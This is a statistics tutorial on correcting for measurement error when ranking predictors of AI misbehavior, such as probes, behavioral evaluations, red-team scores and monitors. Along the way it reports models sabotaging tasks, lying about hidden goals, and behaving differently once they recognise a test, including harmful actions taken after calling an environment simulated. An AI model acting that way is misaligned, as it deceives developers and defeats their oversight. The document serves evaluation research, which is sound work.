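# Correcting for Measurement Error When Comparing Predictors of AI Misbehavior

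## What is compared: signals, outcomes and units

Developers of AI models try to predict whether a model will misbehave, for example by lying about its work, helping someone break into a computer, or quietly sabotaging a task. Their measurements come from test scenarios, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, and the model's answers to questions about itself. This report calls any such measurement a *signal*, and the later or separate record of misbehavior the *outcome* (psychologists say "criterion"). Researchers rank signals by how closely each one tracks an outcome. The ranking can be wrong because some signals vary a lot when measured again, which makes them look like worse predictors than steadier versions of the same signals would. Psychologists encountered this problem in mental testing and have had a formula to correct for it since 1904.

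Suppose a developer has two signals for predicting misbehavior in a group of models. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it correlates 0.40 with later misbehavior. The other is a behavioral evaluation, a set of test scenarios in which evaluators count bad actions, and it correlates 0.36. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It would be 1 if later misbehavior rose in exact step with the signal, and it is near 0 if models with high readings misbehave about as much as the rest. The evaluation is also much noisier than the probe. The models' ranking changes when the evaluation is repeated but stays almost the same when the probe is repeated.

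The probe is the slightly better predictor for a developer who must act today on the two numbers available. But the evaluation could well be the better choice for a developer deciding which method to improve, because random noise pulls a correlation toward zero and the evaluation reached 0.36 despite it. Calculating how much the noise lowered that correlation requires first specifying the signal, the outcome it is meant to predict, and the units across which the two are compared.

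### Where the signals come from

To produce a red-team score, people or other models send a system prompts designed to draw out forbidden behavior, and a judge (a person, a text-matching rule or another language model) decides whether each response counts as a success. The usual score is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading, because the rate is the share of attack *goals* met, and studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. The inventors of one published method compared its results from 392 tries with a rival's results from a single try. A harmful request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, to Llama 2 7B, an older open model. With fifty tries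 per request, at a setting that makes the model's wording highly variable, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Earlier researchers, using a different judge, had reported 31% for single tries. Scores also vary randomly because of the words the model samples, any random search the attacker runs, and the judge.

A behavioral evaluation puts the model in a scenario and records what it does. Anthropic's examples of what evaluators can look for in AI agents are altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes what a model can do when pushed to its limit from what it tends to do by default. Red-team scores come closer to measuring the limit and behavioral evaluations the default, so there is no reason to expect both to predict the same outcome equally well.

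*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice models give rather than their misbehavior. The researchers put 2,262 dilemmas to 25 models, sampled 20 answers to each, and had another model record which of two actions each answer recommended. Even on dilemmas that split human raters evenly, a single model's answers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average. In an evaluation like that, resampling the same scenario adds little noise. More noise probably comes from the choice and wording of scenarios.

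Researchers make an activation probe by fitting a classifier to a model's activations on examples already labeled good or bad. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) fed a model the same factual sentence after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and fitted the probe to tell which instruction had come before. A fixed probe on a fixed text gives nearly the same reading every time. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) ran models under different batch sizes and number formats, which should not matter but do change the rounding. It found that 0.076% of probe verdicts flipped when the text was identical, and 12.9% flipped when the rounding had led the model to write different words.

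So random variation in a finished probe's scores comes mostly from the text being scored. Performance also depends on how the probe was built. Across 2,000 probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained under different settings, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. A probe can therefore look almost perfectly repeatable or not very repeatable, depending on whether "repeating" means scoring the same text again, generating new text or building a new probe.

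Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a signal scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In Natarajan and colleagues' comparison, the standard probe scored the deceptive response above the honest one about 98% of the time when the model was explicitly told to lie, but 37% of the time, worse than chance, when it lied under pressure.

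A self-report is a model's answer to a question about itself. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behavior 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. Averaging over that many repetitions leaves little sampling noise, but the format of the items still had a large effect. Direct statements and short scenario questions about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders (the average correlation was −0.07). A self-report can also be measured without sampling. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used the difference between the probabilities a model gives to an admission and to a denial.

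They also used transcript monitors. A monitor is a second language model that reads the record of an agent's actions up to some step and gives that step a suspicion score, here from 0 to 100. The score can vary by chance for two reasons, because the agent could have produced a different transcript and the monitor could have given the same transcript a different score.

### What the signals predict

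Serious misbehavior in ordinary use is rare, and developers want predictions before release, so most studies predict a stand-in. The easiest stand-in to measure is the result of another evaluation. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes testing developers' understanding by showing them one set of results and asking them to forecast a second. It treats failure as a sign that they could not forecast real-world behavior either. Failure on this test is more informative than success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) observes that a model that gets 60% of a standard question set right will do about as well on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set.

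Researchers can also plant the misbehavior by training a model to sabotage work or hold a hidden goal, so they know the right answer in advance. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an audit of three trained saboteurs and two benign models. The human auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models, while an automated auditing agent, working alone, caught only one of the three saboteurs. Planting also allows some comparisons that no one could make by reading transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one is lying, and their probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. But planted misbehavior is artificial. Anthropic's saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing, whereas a model that developed a bad goal on its own might.

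Much work on probes and monitors relies instead on labelled transcripts, whose labels often come from another model. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, but they checked the labels against Claude Fable 5's judgments, so the figure measures disagreement with another model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes its labels from a language-model judge and excludes unlabelled passages from both training and evaluation. If those passages are the hard cases, the score overstates the probe's performance. The outcome, like the signal, is therefore measured with error.

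Misbehavior counted in real use is the outcome people care about, but few outside the developers can get this data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who had access through their work at OpenAI, ran fixed automated graders over about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments and counted how often each of 20 categories of misbehavior appeared. These are still counts of what a grader flags. They also depend on when the counting starts and how long it lasts, a dependence that is mostly hidden in the other outcomes.

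### The unit of analysis

Every correlation is computed across a set of things, such as models, prompts, transcripts or categories of misbehavior. The kind of thing in the set is the correlation's *unit*, and the claim that a signal predicts misbehavior can't be checked until the unit is specified. If the unit is the model, the claim means that models with higher scores misbehave more, which helps a customer choose between two models. If the unit is the transcript, and all the transcripts come from one model, it means that conversations with higher scores are worse, which a monitor needs to know to stop a bad one. If the unit is the category, it means that the kinds of misbehavior that score higher before release are more common afterward, which helps a developer decide where to put safeguards but may not help the customer.

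Studies of self-reports show how much the choice of unit matters. Across 25 models, Contreras found an average correlation of 0.09 between what models report about themselves and how human raters see their behavior. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied one model at a time, across some 54 runs with varied settings, and put the questionnaire and the behavioral task in the same conversation. The correlation was +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two studies' results don't contradict each other, but neither could be used to predict the other. The unit may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different questionnaires and tasks.

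Taubenfeld and colleagues used the same material to compare different models and to compare statements within a single model. Across models, self-reports often failed to predict which model would show more of a trait. Within single models, the relationship between self-reports and behavior was inconsistent across statements, and for several traits, models acted less on the statements they endorsed more strongly. The researchers sensibly do not treat this as a stable inverse law.

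Results can depend on the unit of comparison because differences between models can hide a pattern that holds within each model. Suppose one model gets high probe readings on everything and seldom misbehaves, while another gets low readings and misbehaves often. Even if higher readings mark the worse transcripts within each model, the probe looks useless, or worse than useless, when the transcripts are pooled. The same effect appears in work on language models' errors in different human languages. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), one internal measure has a pooled correlation of +0.296 that shrinks to +0.061 after controlling for language, while another goes from −0.009 to −0.127. Screening on the pooled figures would have kept the first measure and dropped the second, even though the second has the stronger correlation after the control. *Adversarial Concept Search*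 (2026) reports a predictor of errors that looks weak across all languages together but often moderate or strong within each.

Pooling categories of misbehavior causes a similar problem, because some are always common and others always rare. A forecast that captures only this difference will still correlate highly with actual rates. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) between predicted and actual rates across 60 pairs of category and deployment. For GPT-5.4, however, their method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

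The unit also determines how much data is available. A study of transcripts can have thousands of data points, while a study of models rarely has more than a few dozen. On verbosity, the one trait where self-report seemed to work, Contreras found a correlation of 0.40 across 25 models, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.70. If the probe and the evaluation in the opening case were compared across that few models, the gap between 0.40 and 0.36 would be meaningless even before accounting for measurement noise.

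### Error, reliability and validity

A *replicate* is one repetition of a measurement under conditions the researcher treats as interchangeable, such as different random seeds or wordings. The *true score* of a unit is the average it would get over all replicates. *Random error* is the part of an observed score that changes from replicate to replicate and averages out in the long run. For example, if a model would take the bad action in 30% of an endless series of runs, its true score is 0.30. If it takes the bad action in nine of twenty actual runs, its observed score is 0.45, and the random error is +0.15.

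*Systematic error* remains however often one repeats the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attackers actually defeat half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it errs in different directions, so the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. Running more attacks would not correct this difference. With that judge held fixed, 0.46 and 0.60 are the "true scores", because a true score is the long-run average of an instrument's measurements, whether or not the instrument is accurate.

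Evaluations of AI models have their own systematic error because models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it classed 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of real traffic. A model that behaves better when it spots a test will look too safe however many times the test is repeated. Spotting a test may also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic replayed real security incidents in simulation, two models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, though the company is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Some evaluators try to make tests more like real use. The UK's AI Security Institute, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Others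 try to measure the difference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model says it suspects a test in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic, and finds similar levels except on jailbreak prompts.

*Reliability* is the share of the observed variance across units that comes from differences in their true scores. If four fifths of the variance in a group of models' scores reflects real differences in their long-run averages and one fifth is luck, reliability is 0.8. Reliability depends on the set of units as well as the signal. An evaluation that easily separates a careful model from a reckless one may have almost no reliability among five near-identical versions of the careful one. Estimating reliability requires repeated measurements and a careful definition of what counts as a repetition.

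*Validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and a reliable measurement is not necessarily valid. Contreras's questionnaire had reliabilities of at least 0.93 by the usual index, yet its results barely tracked behavior. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while human raters judged it much more guarded than average. The working measure of a predictive signal's validity is its correlation with the outcome. In the opening case, 0.40 and 0.36 are both estimates of validity, and low reliability has reduced the second more than the first.

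## How random error lowers a correlation and how the formula reverses it

The British psychologist Charles Spearman published the correction in 1904, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*. The correction gives the factor by which chance errors shrink the correlation between two measurements. Most of its three-step derivation follows from the definition of a true score, but one step needs an assumption that a study of AI models can easily violate.

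### From "observed = true + error" to the attenuation formula

Take a group of models, each with a reading on some signal and a later count of misbehavior. Split both numbers into two parts:

signal reading = true signal score + signal error

outcome reading = true outcome score + outcome error

These lines are true by definition, because the error is the gap between a reading and the true score. The definition of a true score also guarantees that each unit's errors average to zero. Errors therefore can't be systematically higher for models with high true scores, so across units they are uncorrelated with the true scores of both the signal and the outcome. This requires the replicates actually run to be a fair draw from the replicates that define the true score. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a developer defines the true score over all wordings of a test but gives some models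 only the easy ones.

The first step concerns variance. When two quantities are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so

variance of readings = variance of true scores + variance of errors

Reliability is the share of the variance in readings that comes from variance in the true scores, so the standard deviation of the true scores equals the standard deviation of the readings times the square root of the reliability.

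The second step concerns covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Multiplying a signal reading by an outcome reading produces four products: true score with true score, true signal score with outcome error, signal error with true outcome score, and error with error. The two mixed products average to zero for the reason just given. The last averages to zero only if the signal's errors are unrelated to the outcome's errors, which the definitions do not guarantee. This assumption may well fail if a developer computes both numbers from the same transcripts or has the same judge score both. If it holds, the covariance of the readings equals the covariance of the true scores.

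The third step puts the two together. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. Noise leaves the top of this fraction alone and enlarges the bottom, which gives

observed r = true r × √(signal reliability × outcome reliability)

Suppose a behavioral evaluation's true scores and errors each have a standard deviation of 2 across models, and the outcome's true scores have a standard deviation of 4 and its errors 3. The variances of the readings are then 4 + 4 = 8 and 16 + 9 = 25, so the reliabilities are 4/8, or 0.50, and 16/25, or 0.64. If the covariance is 5.1, the true correlation is 5.1 / (2 × 4), or 0.64, and the observed correlation is 5.1 / (2.83 × 5), or 0.36.

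The formula describes what happens on average, so correlations computed from a couple of dozen models will scatter widely around the value the formula gives. Adding models reduces the scatter but not the shrinkage. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a classic textbook by Udny Yule, describes the gap between the true and the observed correlation as one that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen". Measuring each model several times and averaging the results does lessen the gap, because averaging raises the reliability.

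### Two ways to undo the shrinkage

Spearman's correction turns the formula around. The *full correction* divides by both sources of shrinkage:

fully corrected r = observed r / √(signal reliability × outcome reliability)

It estimates the correlation between the two sets of true scores, which is what a study would find if it could repeat both measurements without end. The *outcome-only correction* leaves the signal as it is:

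outcome-corrected r = observed r / √(outcome reliability)

This estimates how strongly the signal's actual readings, including their noise, correlate with the true outcome. The choice between the two depends on the purpose of the comparison.

*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* presents Spearman's original version of the correction, which uses two measurements of each variable instead of a reliability coefficient. Pairing each measurement of the first variable with each measurement of the second gives four correlations. Spearman took their geometric mean and divided it by the square root of the product of two more correlations, one between the two measurements of the first variable and one between the two measurements of the second. The result is the same as the full correction, because two replicates of a signal share only their true scores, and under the assumptions above the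 correlation between them is the reliability. This version requires more assumptions, because it involves four sets of errors and each must be uncorrelated with the other three.

The reliability in the formula must describe the scores being correlated. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, state this rule for machine-learning scores that change with the random seed used in training. Under their rule, the formula uses the reliability of one seed if the scores come from single seeds, and the higher reliability of the averages if the scores are averaged over several seeds. Using the single-seed reliability for averages would correct for noise that averaging had already removed.

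Li and Ni also give a real example of how large the adjustment can be. They compared two published scores for how hard a training image is for a classifier to learn. One measures the size of the classifier's error early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. They took the two scores from different training runs so that the scores would not share errors. Across 50,000 images, the correlation was 0.64, and correction raised it to 0.88. A reader of the raw figure would think the scores measure related but distinct things, but after correction they appear close to interchangeable. Li and Ni corrected cautiously, dividing by the upper end of each reliability's plausible range, because poorly estimated reliabilities can produce impossible correlations above one.

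### When the outcome-only correction changes a ranking

When several signals predict the same outcome, the outcome-only correction divides all their correlations by the same positive number, the square root of the outcome's reliability. It therefore cannot change the signals' ranking. It also cannot make a doubtful gap between two correlations more convincing, because the gap and its margin of error grow in the same proportion. With an outcome reliability of 0.64, both grow by 25%, so a gap of 0.04 becomes 0.05.

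"One outcome" has to mean the same record of misbehavior across the same units. Two signals checked against different records need different divisors, which can change their order. For example, if a probe correlates 0.40 with judge-labelled transcripts whose reliability is 0.81, and an evaluation correlates 0.36 with deployment counts whose reliability is 0.49, correcting for outcome noise gives 0.40 / 0.9 = 0.44 for the probe and 0.36 / 0.7 = 0.51 for the evaluation. The order can also change when two studies use the same outcome measure on different groups of models, because the measure is less reliable in a group of very similar models. The correction makes the outcomes equally free of noise, but it can't make them records of the same behavior.

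### Three signals and one outcome

This illustrative example adds reliabilities and a third signal, a red-team score, to the opening case, where the probe had a correlation of 0.40 and the evaluation 0.36. All three signals predict the same outcome across the same models, and the outcome's reliability is 0.64. The "ceiling" is the square root of the product of the signal's reliability and the outcome's reliability. It is the correlation we would observe if the signal's true scores tracked the true outcome perfectly.

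| Signal | Reliability | Observed r | Ceiling | Outcome-only correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Behavioral evaluation | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Red-team score | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The probe has the highest correlation of the three on the raw figures and after the outcome-only correction, which cannot change the ranking, but the lowest after the full correction. A fully corrected value is the observed correlation divided by its ceiling. The probe's correlation is about half of a high ceiling, while the other two are more than three fifths of lower ones. The probe is therefore the best of the three as they stand, but it would be the worst if the developer could make all three perfectly repeatable.

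### The break-even rule

Whether the full correction reverses a pair of signals depends on a simple comparison. The signal with the lower observed correlation overtakes the other when

r weaker / √(reliability of weaker) > r stronger / √(reliability of stronger)

The outcome's reliability appears on both sides and has cancelled. For positive correlations, squaring and rearranging gives

reliability of weaker / reliability of stronger < (r weaker / r stronger)²

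For the evaluation and the probe, the right side is (0.36 / 0.40)² = 0.81. The left side is 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56, which is smaller, so the evaluation has the higher correlation after correction. With the probe's reliability at 0.90, this holds whenever the evaluation's reliability is below 0.73, so the estimate of 0.50 could be too low by 0.2 without changing the order.

The evaluation's lead over the red-team score is much more fragile. The right side is (0.30 / 0.36)² = 0.69 and the left side is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72, so the red-team score stays just behind. If its reliability had been 0.34 instead of 0.36, it would have ranked first. A few dozen models are too few to estimate reliability that precisely, so it is reasonable to call the two signals tied.

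Because the ratio of the correlations is squared, noise can account for a small gap in correlation only if the gap in reliability is about twice as large. After correction, a signal whose correlation is 10% lower ranks higher only if its reliability is more than 19% lower, and one whose correlation is half as large needs less than a quarter of the other's reliability. A signal with a lower correlation and a higher reliability can never rank higher after correction. When a published comparison reports no reliabilities, the rule still shows how much they would have to differ for noise to account for the ranking.

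### Noise and AUROC

Many studies of probes and monitors use a yes-or-no label as their outcome and report an AUROC instead of a correlation. Noise in the signal also lowers an AUROC, but the formula is different.

Suppose that the signal's true scores follow a normal, bell-shaped curve among the bad cases and another of the same width among the good ones. Draw one case of each kind at random. The difference between their scores also follows a normal curve. Its average is the distance between the two centers, and its standard deviation is √2 times the standard deviation within either class. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

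AUROC = Φ(distance between centers / (√2 × standard deviation within a class))

Φ turns a number of standard deviations into the share of a normal curve that lies below that point, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1.28) is 0.90. Φ⁻¹ goes the other way. Now add normal random error of equal size to both classes. The centers stay where they were, and both curves get wider by a factor of one over the square root of the reliability *within* a class. Therefore

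observed AUROC = Φ(√(within-class reliability) × Φ⁻¹(true AUROC))

With a true AUROC of 0.90 and a within-class reliability of 0.5, the calculation is 1.28 × 0.71 = 0.91, and Φ(0.91) is 0.82.

The statistician David Faraggi worked out the equal-variance case in *The effect of random measurement error on receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves*. Wang and Feng (2023) apply it to blood tests for cancer in *A Flexible Method for Diagnostic Accuracy with Biomarker Measurement Error*. Researchers in that field screen candidate markers with cheap, noisy laboratory tests and drop some that might do well with a more exact and more expensive test. In Wang and Feng's example, a marker has an observed AUROC of 0.75, and its errors vary as much as its true scores within each class. A noise-free test would raise the AUROC to 0.83. They add that the same formula works when the two classes have different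 variances, using the ratio of the total error variance of both classes to their total true variance.

This formula requires the reliability within each class, which is easy to confuse with the reliability across all cases pooled. The pooled reliability is higher because it includes the difference between good and bad cases as true variance. In the example with a true AUROC of 0.90 and equal numbers of good and bad cases, the pooled reliability is 0.65 and the within-class reliability is 0.5. Using 0.65 would correct the observed AUROC of 0.82 only to 0.87.

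The correction also assumes that scores follow normal curves, and Wang and Feng warn that it can be noticeably biased when scores are very skewed. Signals of AI misbehavior will often be skewed, since a monitor is likely to give most ordinary transcripts a suspicion score near zero. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2017), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, offer a version that first transforms the scores by their ranks, so the original scores need not be normal. They tried it on data from 1,209 Swiss women, testing whether a urine marker of painkiller use could identify the 128 who had signs of impaired kidney function. The marker's values were strongly skewed and not very repeatable (the reliabilities were 0.65 among the cases and 0.50 among the rest). The observed AUROC of 0.589 rose to 0.611 with the normal-curve formula and to 0.618 with the rank-based version, whose 95% interval ran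 from 0.549 to 0.684. For this weak signal, correcting for substantial noise changed the estimate by less than its existing uncertainty.

The break-even rule also works for AUROCs if you replace each correlation with Φ⁻¹ of the AUROC. For two signals with observed AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80, these values are 1.04 and 0.84, and the squared ratio of the second to the first is 0.66. After correction, the second signal ranks higher if its within-class reliability is less than 66% of the first's.

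Under this model, noise moves an AUROC toward 0.5 but never past it. In experiments by Natarajan and colleagues, the deception probe had an AUROC of 37% on lies told under pressure. Random error in the readings can't explain this worse-than-chance result, though luck in which cases were in the test might. If the probe's within-class reliability were 0.5, its true AUROC would be about 32%.

### Wrong labels and AUROC

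Errors in a yes-or-no outcome work differently, because the label can only be right or wrong. In *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard setup for medical tests, in which some patients labelled sick are healthy and some labelled healthy are sick. Labelling errors are unrelated to the score if, among the truly sick, mislabelled and correctly labelled patients have the same distribution of scores, and likewise among the truly healthy. If so, the score distribution in each labelled group is a mixture of the distributions for truly sick and truly healthy patients.

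The effect on the AUROC follows from counting pairs of one labelled positive and one labelled negative. Let *p* be the share of labelled positives that are truly positive, and *n* the share of labelled negatives that are truly negative.

- With probability *pn* both labels are right, and the labelled positive scores higher with a chance equal to the true AUROC.
- With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *n*) both labels are wrong, the two cases have swapped places, and the chance is one minus the true AUROC.
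- Otherwise both cases belong to the same true class, and the chance is one half.

Adding these up and subtracting 0.5 gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (*p* + *n* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 90% of the labelled positives and 98% of the labelled negatives are right, the factor is 0.88, and a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.85. Small error rates lower the AUROC only slightly. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated that 0.74% of the labels in their training data were wrong overall. If that rate applied to each group, a perfect signal would still score 0.993.

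Labeling errors lower a measured AUROC much more when misbehavior is rare. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of the judge's positive labels and 90% of its negative labels are correct, and a signal with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.84. In deployment traffic where only 1% of transcripts are bad, most of the judge's flags fall on good transcripts because there are so many more of them, and only 15% of its positive labels are correct. The measured AUROC then falls to 0.56, although the true AUROC is still 0.90. Someone comparing this figure with the test-set result could wrongly conclude that the signal had failed to generalize.

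Label errors of this kind pull the AUROC of every signal scored against the same labels toward 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change the signals' ranking, just as noise in a shared outcome doesn't change the ranking of correlations. This is also why Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) could show, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, that one can train a classifier for the best AUROC without knowing how often its labels are wrong, though recovering the true AUROC does require knowing this. Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis*, take the two shares as known from outside data. They note that without these shares, or without the assumption that errors are unrelated to scores, the labelled data cannot determine the true curves. That assumption is doubtful for language-model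 judges, which probably err most on the borderline transcripts to which a probe gives middling scores.

When the signal is noisy and some labels are wrong, the correction for label errors comes first. For example, if the true AUROC is 0.90, the within-class reliability is 0.5 and the label factor is 0.88, noise in the signal lowers the AUROC to 0.82, and label errors lower it further to 0.78. Dividing the excess over 0.5 by 0.88 reverses the effect of the label errors, and the correction for noise then recovers the true AUROC.

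### Why error in a predictor biases a slope and error in the outcome does not

Correlation treats signal and outcome alike, so noise in either one lowers it. A regression slope does not. The slope is the amount by which the predicted outcome rises for each extra point on the signal, and it equals the covariance divided by the variance of the *signal* alone. Noise leaves the covariance as it was. Outcome noise enlarges only the outcome's variance, which is not in the formula, while signal noise enlarges the denominator:

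observed slope = true slope × signal reliability

In the example above, the covariance is 5.1 and the evaluation's true scores have a variance of 4, so the true slope is about 1.3. The readings have a variance of 8, which halves the slope to about 0.64. Eliminating the outcome's error would not change either slope, though it would make the estimate more precise.

On a graph with the signal on the horizontal axis, outcome error moves each point up or down. These moves balance out at any given signal reading, so the line through the middle does not change. Signal error moves points sideways, and these moves do not balance out at a given reading. The models with the highest readings are disproportionately those whose readings were raised by error, so their true scores, and therefore their later misbehavior, are closer to the average than their readings suggest. This makes the line flatter. The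 flatter line is the right one for forecasting from equally noisy readings in the future, but it understates the slope on the true scores.

### When a signal seems to add nothing

Developers who already have one signal often ask whether a second adds anything to it. The usual test puts both in a regression, or computes a partial correlation, which is the correlation between the second signal and the outcome after removing from each whatever the first signal predicts. Write r₁ and r₂ for the correlations of the two signals with the outcome and r₁₂ for the correlation between the signals. The partial correlation for the second is

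(r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₁₂²))

Noise in the second signal multiplies both r₂ and r₁₂ by the square root of that signal's reliability. This shrinks the numerator by the same factor, so the second signal seems to add less than it could. Noise in the first signal shrinks r₁ and r₁₂. The test subtracts the product of these two correlations, so it subtracts too little and counts some information that both signals carry as added by the second.

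In the three-signal example, both errors can occur together. Suppose the probe's true scores add no information about the outcome to the evaluation's true scores. The fully corrected correlations with the outcome are 0.53 for the probe and 0.64 for the evaluation, so the two signals' true scores must correlate 0.83 with each other. For the true scores, the probe's partial correlation given the evaluation is zero, and the evaluation's given the probe is 0.42. But the observed correlation between the signals is only 0.56, and the partial correlations computed from the readings are 0.26 for the probe and 0.18 for the evaluation. With 80 units, a partial correlation needs to exceed about 0.22 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a study of that size that got exactly the expected values, the probe would appear to add to the evaluation and the evaluation would appear to add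 nothing to the probe, which is the reverse of what holds for the true scores.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) is mainly about false claims of added value. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove up both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, only reduced it to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions with these ratings, ice cream sales were a significant predictor of deaths 92% of the time, even though they had no effect on them. Larger samples made such errors more frequent, because even a small leftover correlation becomes significant with enough data. In a case with correlations of 0.2 and reliabilities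 of 0.4, the false-positive rate with 30,000 observations was 76%.

Westfall and Yarkoni also criticize an argument relevant to comparing signals, that a new measure is better than an old one because only the new one is significant when both are in the regression. They object partly because of noise, but mostly because one coefficient can fall just above the significance threshold and the other just below it when the two hardly differ. The proper test is whether the coefficients differ from each other. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that when the two measures contribute equally, the chance of wrongly concluding that one is better rises with sample size to a peak, typically between 50% and 65%, and then falls.

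In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) let the reliabilities of the control and the predictor under test differ, and found that the spurious partial correlation rose steadily as the control got noisier. Westfall and Yarkoni had given both the same reliability, and found that false positives were most common at middling reliabilities and rarer at very low ones. False positives became rarer because whenever the control was very unreliable, the predictor under test was too, so nothing could reach significance. Their result therefore doesn't show that a very unreliable control is safer than a mediocre one. Signals of AI misbehavior differ a lot in reliability, so the later analysis is the better guide to them.

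The remedy is to correct all three correlations, including the one between the signals, before computing the partial correlation. In the example, this recovers the true values of zero and 0.42. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error and the relationships together. They tested the approach on 604 people who had taken two rival personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 kinds of behavior. Three traits were supposed to be the same in both questionnaires, but in ordinary regression the two versions of a trait seemed to predict many behaviors independently. Such cases almost disappeared once the model allowed for measurement error. When a study measures each signal only once, so that reliability can't be estimated, they suggest assuming a range of reliabilities and checking whether the conclusion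 holds throughout.

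## Measuring the reliability of a model that answers differently each time

Every correction in the last section needs a reliability, which is estimated by measuring the same units more than once. Psychologists usually do this by giving people the same test on another day. An evaluator can repeat a measurement of an AI model in many ways, and the reliability of the same score can depend on which one they use.

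### What counts as a repetition

| What changes | What stays fixed | Question the reliability answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Prompts, judge, scaffold | Would the same test rank the models the same way if run again? |
| Wording of the prompts | Scenarios, judge, scaffold | Does the ranking depend on how the evaluator phrased the scenarios? |
| Judge | The models' answers | Would another judge rank the models the same way? |
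| Scaffold | Models and tasks | Does the ranking hold when other software runs the models? |
| Training of the probe | The texts it scores | Would a newly built probe rank the same texts the same way? |
| Date | Everything the evaluator controls | Does the ranking hold over time? |

A *scaffold* is the software that gives a model its tools and carries its work from one step to the next.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses two terms from mental testing for the most common ways to repeat a measurement. *Test–retest* reliability comes from running the same prompts again with the same settings, and *parallel-forms* reliability comes from rewording the same questions. The guide adds that retests of a language model can also pick up unannounced updates by the company that hosts it. If the company changed the model between two test dates,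 part of the difference in scores is a real change in behavior. An evaluator who counts that change as error will underestimate the reliability and then correct too much.

Running a model deterministically does not remove the problem. Evaluators often set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero so that the model always picks the most probable next word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models and had a judge model label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature zero, with five seeds per request, the label still changed at least once on 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to the judge, whose inconsistency alone explains at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model. Even if the hardware and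 the judge were perfectly consistent, so that rerunning the test reproduced every score exactly and the test–retest reliability was 1, rewording the requests could still put the models in a different order.

Near-perfect repeatability can also be an artifact. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language-model judges to score the same answers three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the last character, because the service relaying the requests was returning stored replies. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges almost never contradict themselves.

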